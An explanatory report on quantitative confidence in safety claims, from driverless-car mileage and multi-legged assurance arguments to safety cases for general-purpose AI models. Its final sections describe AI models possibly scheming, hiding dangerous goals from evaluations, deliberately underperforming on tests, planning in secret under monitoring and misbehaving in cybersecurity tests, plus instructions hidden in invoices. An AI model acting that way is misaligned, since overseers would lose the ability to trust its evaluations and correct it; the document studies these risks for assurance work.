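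Small doubts about each update also add up. If each of ten updates has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the assessor can be only 90% confident (φ = 0.9) that the latest version is no worse than the original. At that confidence, with a 69-million-mile record from the original version, the latest version still has to drive about 117 million miles.

The belief behind φ is also strict, because even an update that makes the car 1% more dangerous counts as worse. Assessors may find a looser belief easier to defend. If they were certain that retraining could at most double the fatal accident rate, each old mile would count as about half a new mile in the same worst-case calculation. The 69 million old miles would then leave about 35 million new miles to drive.

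### Why a trend does not vouch for the latest update

Developers may argue that their updates have steadily improved the system, so the latest update probably has too. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. They compared each model's forecasts with what happened next and used the errors to correct later forecasts. They found the method useful for planning road tests, but advised against using it to decide whether a car is safe.

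Apart from the weaknesses of disengagement counts, extrapolation is unreliable because the average can fall even if some updates made things worse. If the latest update greatly increased the failure rate, the model's forecast would not change until failures occurred, and by then passengers would have been riding in the car. Zhao and colleagues say that extrapolation could support a safety claim if someone showed that every update reduces dangerous failures, but that nobody has yet devised such an argument and it may not be feasible.

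A record of past updates can still help estimate φ. If all 20 past updates were harmless, the formula for past successes gives an estimate of about 0.95. But for fatal accidents, no single version is likely to drive far enough to show that its update was harmless.

Zhao and colleagues think growth models are better used to supply a prior belief for conservative inference. For this, the logs would have to count hazardous situations accurately, including those nobody noticed at the time. The model would also have to be well calibrated at 99% confidence, which analysts have rarely checked. The developer must also be able to separate the log entries by software version. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that store the version with every decision, along with the road type, weather and speed.

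### Growing the fleet in stages

An operator can limit the danger by starting with a few vehicles and adding more as the clean record grows. Rushby and colleagues described aircraft certification this way in 2014. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, far more than flight tests can cover. But regulators need confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service. If nothing goes wrong, that experience is evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

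Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this into confidence bootstrapping, a method for planning a fleet's growth. The assessor states a probability P that the system is fault-free and chooses the confidence required that the next stage will have no mishap. The worst-case calculation for a finite future, described earlier for fault-free components, then gives the longest stage allowed, as a multiple k of all the mishap-free operation so far.

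| Next stage compared with the record (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% confidence | Same stage in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long again | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.41 times as long |
| 3 times | 0.80 | 0.90 | as long again |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.45 times |
| 10 times | 0.86 | 0.93 | 2.32 times |

The periods in the last column are shorter because a larger fleet uses up the allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. A stage with k times the past operation therefore takes √(k + 1) − 1 times as much calendar time as the past operation took. With k = 5, one failure-free year supports about 17 more months.

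Faster production shortens the stage further. In one of their examples, a fleet has grown steadily for five years and the operator can be confident for another 7.2 years. If production then quadruples, that period falls to 4.5 years and takes three years without failure to recover. An operator who wants a longer safety margin can increase production in steps.

For ordinary self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have much confidence that the software is fault-free. For early test driving, they use an approximation that limits each stage to a multiple of the accident-free driving so far. If the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each stage, that multiple is three. Suppose each vehicle drives 10,000 km a month, with one vehicle running in the first month, three in the second and nine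 in the third. After these 13 accident-free vehicle-months, the nine vehicles may run for another 39 vehicle-months, or about 4.3 months. The approximation works up to about 100 vehicle-months, where the chance of an accident is 1% even at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre.

### The risk in the early stages

In this example, the risk in the first month exceeds the 10% limit because there is no record yet. In the worst case, the whole 20% doubt is about systems that fail almost immediately. Staying within the limit from the start would require about ten days of prior failure-free driving in comparable conditions, with a safeguard against harm such as a safety driver.

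Strigini (2025) illustrated the early risk with a system that its developers claim will have a mishap on at most one mission in ten million. If the claim has a 90% chance of being right, and the system fails on one mission in 100 if it is wrong, the chance of a mishap on the first mission is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Even in the worst case, 1,000 missions without failure would reduce it to about 4 in 100,000. Strigini also suggests looking for a weaker backup claim that holds even if the main one is wrong. If other evidence showed that the system's probability of failure per mission could not exceed 1 in 10,000, the risk on the first mission would be about 1 in 100,000.

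Staging lets the operator stop after the first accident, while only a few vehicles are on the road. It does not make a bad system less likely to cause an accident eventually. In the test-fleet example, the chance of an accident at some point in the programme can still be about 20%. People who share the road with the early vehicles are exposed to that risk, whether or not anyone asked for their consent.

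A single mishap caused by the design invalidates the argument, as it would any claim of fault-freeness. Bishop and colleagues think this is right for early operation, when a safe car should have no accidents. But a car that just met a limit of one accident in 100 million kilometres would have about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres, and about a 50% chance by 70 million. The operator of a large fleet of acceptable cars will therefore eventually have to switch to a method that allows for failures.

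Updates cause problems much sooner because the calculation assumes that the system stays the same from one stage to the next. Bishop and colleagues expect this of vehicles in mines and factories, but not of cars under rapid development. An operator who retrains between stages can carry the record forward only with evidence that the update did no harm. As of 2022, Bishop and colleagues had not worked out how to combine an uncertain φ with the staged calculation.

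## Building two lines of argument for the same claim

In the calculations so far, process evidence sets a prior belief and the operating record updates it. An assessor can also keep them separate and build two argument legs, each meant to support the claim by itself. One leg might rest on statistical testing, and the other on the quality of the development process or on a formal proof. If a hidden mistake invalidates one leg, the other may still support the claim.

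In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood made an early attempt to calculate how much a second line of argument, or leg, adds to confidence in a claim. They treat each leg as evidence and assumptions that together support the claim with a certain confidence. The remaining doubt (one minus the confidence) comes partly from limited evidence and partly from assumptions that may be false. For example, 4,603 failure-free demands support a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, assuming the tests represent real use. An assessor who is only 99% sure of that assumption has a doubt of about 2% instead of 1%, and further testing can never bring it below 1%. A second leg is useful because it may not need the same assumption.

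### The two legs in British nuclear regulation

ONR's guide for inspectors requires two legs of argument for computer-based safety systems. The first, production excellence, requires the supplier to show that it followed accepted standards from specification to commissioning, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must do the checking.

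In the second leg, independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, the supplier's production process and the test programme. Where practical, the team uses different methods from the supplier's, such as a different static analysis tool. The team normally starts after the supplier has finished its checks, so that it examines the version that will go into service.

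The same piece of work cannot count twice. If the production leg has a weakness, the operator must compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness, and cannot then present that work as independent confidence-building. Statistical testing may belong to either leg. If the supplier has already done it, inspectors do not expect anyone to repeat it, but the independent team must assess whether it was adequate.

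The legs also affect each other. If the independent team finds many faults, they cast doubt on the whole production process, so the operator has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. A stronger leg may reduce what inspectors ask of the other, but both have to be sound, so an excellent development record cannot make up for a failed independent check.

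For a system in the middle safety class, inspectors start from a pfd of 10⁻² and may accept 10⁻³ if the case is strong enough. A research report for ONR recommended more guidance on how independent confidence-building can support best-estimate figures for software.

### Why the doubts do not simply multiply

Suppose a testing leg and a proof leg each leave 10% doubt. If one sound leg is enough to establish the claim, the claim can be false only when both legs are unsound. If the legs fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

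Now suppose half of each leg's doubt comes from one shared assumption, for instance that the requirements are right. There is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, in which case both legs fail together. If it is true, each leg still has a 5.3% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The remaining doubt is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or 5.3%, more than five times the simple product. The formula has the same form as the one for two protection channels with a shared fault.

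| Part of each leg's 10% doubt that comes from a shared assumption | Doubt left by both legs |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| A tenth | 1.8% |
| A quarter | 3.1% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

Improving the legs separately hardly helps once they share much. In the case where half is shared, cutting each leg's own doubt to a tenth of its size would reduce the total only from 5.3% to 5.0%. It is better to find the shared assumption and check it. The commonest ones are these:

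| What the legs share | How it can defeat both | How to reduce the sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The proof shows that the program meets the wrong specification, and the test checker, written from the same document, accepts the wrong answers | Write the checker from what the plant or vehicle physically needs |
| Operational profile | The testers never try a certain situation, and the proof assumes that it cannot arise | Compare both with records from real use |
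| Assessors | The same people make the same misjudgement about both legs | Use separate teams that report before they confer |
| Data and labels, for a learned system | A kind of scene is missing or mislabelled in both the training and the test data | Have someone else collect and label the test data |

Separate teams reduce the problem but do not remove it. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Independent laboratories checked each other's results for more than a century and still overstated their accuracy. Bloomfield and Littlewood also expect doubt about one leg to raise doubt about the other. If testers find that their tests did not represent real use, the assessor should wonder whether the specification is wrong too, because the engineers evidently understood the application less well than they thought.

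### What a second leg adds in simple cases

Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through examples in which a testing leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if the assumption is true, the limited number of tests leaves 10% doubt, so this leg alone gives 81% confidence.

Adding another testing leg of the same strength raises confidence to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both assumptions are false, and to 89.1% if that chance is 1%. Confidence cannot exceed 90% in these examples because two valid testing legs count as no better than one.

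Adding a proof leg raises confidence further. If its specification has a 90% chance of being right, and a proof from a right specification establishes the claim, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. If the doubt about the proof is independent of the 19% doubt about the testing leg, the remaining doubt is 0.10 × 0.19, or 1.9%, so confidence is 98.1%. But if the two legs' assumptions are always false together, the tests add nothing to the proof's 90%.

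Most of the gap between 89.1% and 98.1% comes from the examples' cautious assumption about agreement between two sets of tests. If two valid testing legs together made the claim certain, they would reach 97.2%, almost as much as the mixed pair. The figures therefore don't show that a proof is always the better second leg.

A single test failure refutes a proof leg's claim that there are no faults of that kind, but the testing leg may remain valid. With one failure and 6,635 successes, it can still support a pfd below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

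### Littlewood and Wright's model of testing plus verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, replaced these separate sums with a belief network of six variables. The argument's two legs are statistical testing and verification of the system against its specification.

| Variable | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Is the specification correct? | Nothing else in the model |
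| Is the test checker correct? | The specification |
| What is the system's pfd? | The specification |
| Does the system pass verification? | Its pfd and the specification |
| Does it pass all its tests? | Its pfd and the checker |
| Does the assessor accept the claim? | The results of verification and testing |

The specification connects the two legs, because an error in it makes both a bad system and a bad checker more likely. Littlewood and Wright also assumed, pessimistically, that any system passes verification if the specification is wrong and passes the tests if the checker is wrong.

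In their main example, the claim is a pfd below 10⁻³ and the system passes 4,602 tests. The assessor is 80% sure that the specification is right, 80% sure that the checker is right, and thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If the specification is right, the system has a 50% chance of being fault-free and verification gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the specification is wrong, the system has a 20% chance of being fault-free. A faulty system has an average pfd of 10⁻³. Before seeing any results, the assessor has 21% doubt about the claim.

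The middle row below contains their published results, and their formula gives the other two.

| Chance that specification and checker are both wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

In the middle row, verification removes only a sixth of the doubt left by testing. Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 0.9%, about a seventh of the correct figure. About 94% of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the checker are both wrong.

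In the last row, passing verification increases the doubt. A system always passes against a wrong specification but only sometimes against a right one, so every pass makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. The assessor's doubt about the specification rises from 20% to 30% after the tests and to 35% after verification. Testing has already ruled out most of the bad systems that verification could have caught, so verification does little to offset this increase.

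In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, a reduction of almost two-thirds. They describe the doubts about the specification and the checker as positively associated, but the probabilities they used make the association negative. The probability that both are wrong is 10%, whereas independence would give 17.5%. If the doubts were independent, the same formula would leave 6.9% doubt, and with a positive association of the same size it would leave 9.1%. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is therefore more realistic for this example.

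### When favourable evidence does serious damage

Littlewood and Wright searched for cases in which each line of argument raises confidence by itself, but adding the second to the first lowers it. In the clearest case, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt about ninetyfold.

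This assessor is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that only about 1% of systems built to a right specification are fault-free. Verification would therefore succeed less than 1% of the time if the specification were right, but every time if it were wrong. After a success, the assessor's doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to almost 4%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the verification result, because the tests had raised the doubt only from 0.034% to 0.042%. Littlewood and Wright instead attribute the drop in confidence to the tests, which had already weakened belief in the specification.

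They concede that real experts may never hold such beliefs, but the mechanism is plausible. If engineers prove a large, complicated program correct on the first attempt, a sensible reviewer will ask whether they proved the right thing.

Clean tests alone can also reduce confidence, as in the earlier calculations about tests that cannot fail. In one example, 17,921 clean tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken checker becomes the more likely explanation. This cannot happen if the claim is that the system is fault-free, since a fault-free system passes every test whether or not the checker works. Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding clean tests to a helpful verification leg reduced confidence, though in one case the tests raised it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

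### Calculating confidence across a whole argument

A real assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptable, contains far more than two legs. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on others, down to individual items of evidence. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts.

A belief network can represent shared assumptions directly, as Littlewood and Wright's does, but somebody has to supply many probabilities. Even their simplified model of two legs needed 12 parameters.

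Dempster-Shafer methods let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For example, an assessor might assign 70% to a claim being true and 10% to its being false, and leave 20% open because the evidence is inconclusive. The belief in the claim is then 70%, and its plausibility is 90%. Combining evidence from several sources is difficult because the original rule assumes that the sources are independent, and the many rival rules that researchers have proposed give different answers.

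Subjective logic uses a similar division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extended it to every link in an argument. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

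so 38 favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give 95% belief and 5% uncertainty. In their example, each step of the argument has this much uncertainty. Even with complete confidence in the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 86%.

Herd and colleagues admit that their main formulas require independent sources and that people often violate this requirement, for instance when several metrics rely on the same dataset or AI model. In the example above, if an assessor calculates two metrics from the same 38 observations and combines them as independent sources, the formula counts 76 observations and the uncertainty falls from 5% to 2.6% without any new data. Subjective logic has another rule for dependent sources, which averages them, but Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

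Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use ordinary probability and choose a different formula for each step. Before anyone calculates confidence, reviewers have to establish that the argument is logically sound and resolve every serious objection to it. The table shows what their formulas give for three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

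| How the subclaims support the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of the conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
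| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers give results from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula, so the choice of formula matters more than the precision of the inputs. The last two rows apply when two legs support the same claim. Where the result falls between their values depends on how much the legs share.

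Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubt about that choice with a separate claim, which they call a sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence, static analysis gives 90%, and the two together give 99.5% if they are independent. They multiply this by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two are diverse and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. Multiplying this way assumes that the claim has no support if the legs overlap, but even complete overlap would leave the 95% from testing. Assuming complete overlap for the 10% doubt about the sideclaim gives about 99%.

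Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas for supporting legs also cannot reproduce Littlewood and Wright's finding that a second leg may reduce confidence, because the combined result, before the sideclaim is applied, is never below that of the stronger leg. Where subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, they recommend a belief network designed for that argument.

### Graydon and Holloway's objections and the replies

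In 2017, Graydon and Holloway published a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in an argument. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used belief networks and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the main examples and argue that their own method avoids such results.

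One problem is that the average can stay high when one subclaim is weak. If 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims have 95% confidence and the other has 10%, the average is still 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would already have rejected the argument, because nobody could judge a subclaim with 10% confidence to be true. This deals with the extreme case. But if reviewers accept a subclaim that deserves only 60% confidence, the average is 93%, and they will notice the weakness only if they look at the individual figures.

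The average also differs from confidence that a system is safe. In the table above, 85% is the share of the risk that the assessor expects the argument to cover. If "safe" means that the system controls all three hazards, and the doubts are independent, confidence that the system is safe is 61%.

A related objection is that dividing the argument more finely can change the average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that splitting one test campaign into ten would leave less confidence in each part, so the overall figure should not jump. That is true if assessors reconsider every figure after the split, but the calculation does not require them to.

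Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is stronger in an example about a list of hazards. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, one belief network method reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the list, so their result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. The larger drop makes sense because an argument that covers every listed hazard is worth little if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

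Graydon and Holloway also found no evidence that the methods were practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, made a first estimate of the time needed by counting the decisions a user has to make. For an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence, close to the average of six published cases, they estimated 14 hours for a belief network method and 26 for a Dempster-Shafer method. Their own method, Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief, would take 13 hours with sensible default settings but 270 hours in the worst case.

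These times are guesses, as Diemert and Weber say. They allow five minutes to judge each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. If judging an item took an hour, the belief network estimate would rise from 14 hours to about 135. The method also uses standard settings at each step, so the estimate leaves out the work of finding assumptions that distant parts of the argument share. The calculation may take a manageable amount of time, but the study does not show that its results are right.

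### Choosing between two legs and one prior

An assessor who could state every dependence correctly would not need to choose. Littlewood and Wright's network is a single prior that both kinds of evidence update. The choice matters because real assessors can state only a few of their beliefs.

Two legs are better when the main worry is that one kind of evidence may be invalid. For example, if the test checker might be unable to recognise a dangerous failure, more tests will not help, but a proof from a specification that somebody else wrote may. Two legs also suit a regulator who must accept or reject a system but has no sound basis for a number such as θ. A single prior updated by tests is better when the assessor has a relevant record of past projects, trusts the tests and needs a figure for a plant's risk model.

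The worst mistake is to use the same evidence in both ways. In the earlier driverless car example, process evidence justified a θ of 0.9, and 69 million miles without a death raised confidence to 95%. Suppose the assessor now presents the process evidence as a second leg with 10% doubt and multiplies the two doubts. The doubt falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the assessor has no new evidence, because the 95% already included the process evidence.

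A subtler version occurs when both legs start from the same general good opinion of a supplier. Suppose an assessor was 80% confident before looking at either leg, and each leg alone raises this to 90%. Each leg then raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. If the legs are otherwise independent, together they raise the odds to 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20:1, which is 95% confidence. Multiplying the two 10% doubts would give 1% doubt, or 99% confidence, which is too high because the initial good opinion is counted twice.

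The assessor can avoid both errors by writing down the starting belief once and asking how much each leg alone would change it. The assessor can then list the assumptions behind each leg, mark those that appear in both and estimate the chance that any of them is false. The final doubt cannot be lower than that chance. If the developer of a learned system collected the data, wrote the labels and chose the test routes, the two legs may share so many assumptions that the second adds very little.

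## Judging claims about general-purpose AI models

The learned systems discussed so far have one job each, such as driving a car. Anyone can ask a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google DeepMind's Gemini, to answer questions, write programs or carry out long tasks with software tools. The same mathematics applies if an assessor can supply the inputs: a defined failure, an operational profile, a system that stays the same, an engineering goal (ε) and a defensible prior confidence (θ).

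### Which inputs a general-purpose model can supply

The answer depends mostly on how narrowly the claim limits the model's use.

| Input | One fixed task | Open-ended use |
|---|---|---|
| Defined failure | A wrong entry in a form | Often no agreed right answer, or a vague term such as "severe harm" |
| Operational profile | The queue of incoming work | Whatever users ask, which changes from week to week |
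| Unchanged system | One version with fixed instructions | The provider may change the model, its tools or its instructions |
| ε and θ | Results of earlier models on the same task | Few comparable models with known failure rates |

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability in the usual way, as the probability of completing the next n tasks without failure under a given operational profile. The definition requires the tasks to be independent, so it does not cover long conversations or the work of AI agents, where each step depends on earlier ones through memory or tools.

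*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways in which these models differ from the systems engineers usually assess. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, so they argue that the model is no worse than an existing system, which may itself be uncertified. A company that builds a product on another company's model may also find that the provider has changed the model.

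Even the profile of ordinary chat is unstable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but an assessor would have to allow for those changes too.

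### Why heavy use is not a failure-free record

People send language models billions of queries a day. Under the zero-failure rule, a billion queries without a failure would support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ on the probability of failure per query. A day's use of a popular model could therefore support a claim of ultra-high reliability, but only if somebody would have noticed any failure.

A large operating record can provide almost no evidence of reliability if failures are not logged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. A software setting had switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging, and nobody noticed for eleven months. In that time an assessor could have counted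 133 million exchanges with no recorded failure, which would appear to support a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability of failure per exchange.

Anthropic later had one of its models search all the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many harmful transcripts the model missed.

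The total is also the wrong measure of exposure. Most of the contractors had no interest in weapons, so their exchanges are weak evidence of how the model would treat somebody who did. If only 100 exchanges were real attempts to get help with weapons, a clean record would show only that the model gives it in fewer than 3% of attempts.

Delay in discovering failures weakens the record further. Suppose a model plants flaws in programs, and people take a year on average to discover each flaw. After six weeks of steady use, they would have discovered only about 5.5% of the failures. By the earlier formula for imperfect detection, the bound would be 18 times weaker than the count of uses alone would imply. If victims reported only half of the failures they discovered, it would be 36 times weaker.

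### A model confined to one task

The method works much better when a company uses a general-purpose model for one fixed job. Suppose the job is to copy the amount and due date from suppliers' invoices into a payment system. A failure is any wrong amount or date. The company keeps the model version and the wording of the instructions fixed, and clears the model's memory before each invoice. To test the model, the company draws invoices at random from the incoming post, and a clerk reads each one without seeing the model's answer.

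The company wants 95% confidence that the model fails on at most one invoice in 1,000, and its engineering goal is one in 10,000. The conservative formula from the driverless car example gives the number of invoices the model must process without failure. The last column shows how often a model that just meets the goal would fail at least once during the test.

| Prior confidence (θ) | Failure-free invoices needed | Chance that a model at the goal fails the test |
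|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 8,370 | 57% |
| Zero-failure rule, with no prior | 3,000 | 26% |

The company would find θ = 0.9 hard to defend. It knows little about how the provider trained the model, and a high score on a public benchmark measures performance on other tasks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers could build on a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently supply one.

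The company can count past successes here, which isn't possible for cars. The formula requires eight earlier models that met the goal on the same kind of work. To show that they did, the company would have to check about 30,000 invoices for each model, or 240,000 in all. This would save it from checking about 2,200 invoices in the new test, so it makes sense only if the records for the earlier models already exist.

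Process evidence that supports only a θ below about 0.56 saves no testing, because the claim then requires more tests than the zero-failure rule does. But this claim is modest enough that the company can avoid the argument about θ by assuming θ = 0.1 and checking 5,710 invoices. At two minutes each, that takes a clerk about 190 hours.

The company should decide in advance what it will do after a mistake. If it thinks the model's failure rate cannot be below one in a million, a single mistake raises the requirement at θ = 0.9 from 830 invoices to about 7,700.

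The result is valid only for this task and setup. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A change to the instructions therefore needs the same caution as retraining. The test also doesn't measure how the model handles fraud, because somebody who hides instructions to the model in an invoice is choosing the input to make the model fail, and a random sample of past invoices may contain no such attack.

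### How developers argue that their models are safe enough

No developer can make a comparable calculation for catastrophic harm from open-ended use. Since 2024, developers and government researchers have instead adapted safety cases (assurance cases about safety) from other industries. The UK's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

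*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first full attempt at such a case, a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and examined nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions.

Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 rests on four general claims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses each one in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

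- **Training practice:** Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals.
- **Evaluations:** Simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internal workings and monitored trials found no evidence of such goals.
- **Validity of the evaluations:** The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks.
- **Limits and safeguards:** The model cannot plan well enough in secret to do great harm while Anthropic monitors it.

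The training claim serves as a prior, and part of it depends on the model's resemblance to an earlier one, Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes in scale and training might be too large for the earlier model's good behaviour to give strong assurance. The same doubt arises after retraining, but nobody gave it a probability.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about the third claim, on which the value of the evaluations depends. It also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious disasters, but little evidence against rare or delayed ones.

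Neither organisation put a number on its confidence. METR noted that Anthropic never said how often misaligned behaviour would have to occur to count against its conclusion. Without that frequency, an assessor has no ε and cannot calculate how much testing would support the claim. METR was harsher about another Anthropic argument, on the risk from models that automate research, finding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

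In August 2026, after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty. The August report breaks the expected harm down into products of separate terms but rates those terms in words, so readers cannot tell whether the new rating means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk.

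Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt could improve the argument. To make the estimates reproducible, they used language models to simulate a panel of experts who revise their answers in rounds. Reproducible estimates can still be inaccurate, and experts simulated by the same model are likely to share its errors.

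### A close look at one inability argument

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

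For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had six people spend about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. They asked how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If poor test results were twice as likely from a model that lacked the ability as from one that had it, they would raise confidence that the model lacked it from 50% to 67%. Going from 50% to 95% would take a ratio of 19.

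The reviewers reported their judgements in words. They considered numerical estimates too subjective, because the tests overlapped and the main dispute was whether the results would carry over to real use.

| Ability | Claim about DeepMind's own tests | Claim about real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Awareness of its situation | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

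The safety case needs the claims in the last column. The model is safe if it lacks either ability, so in principle the case can survive an error about one of them. But both lines of evidence assume that the model did not deliberately underperform, and the reviewers found no proof that this assumption was true. If each line leaves 20% doubt, and half of that comes from the shared assumption, the two together leave about 11%, compared with 4% if they were independent.

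Barrett and colleagues also disputed the first step, giving examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm of $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike failure is the stronger example. Although it was an accident, it shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it passes ordinary checks.

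### What safety engineers object to, and the replies

The reviewers had to choose that threshold because DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm. DeepMind had said elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. That may be right in principle, but it leaves the assessor without a definition of failure. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

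Another objection is that test results alone are not enough evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety cases for advanced models mostly argue that tests before release found nothing dangerous. Aviation engineers also rely on careful decisions made throughout design. Barrett and colleagues likewise argue that tests of a finished model cannot justify releasing it if it could cause severe harm, and they ask for evidence about the developer's processes and organisation.

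This criticism fits DeepMind's case better than Anthropic's, which does use evidence about training. For example, Anthropic scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them, and staff did a basic check of those by hand. Such work can reveal hazards that tests would miss, but it does not yet justify a particular θ, because nobody has counted how often models that passed such a scan proved safe in long use.

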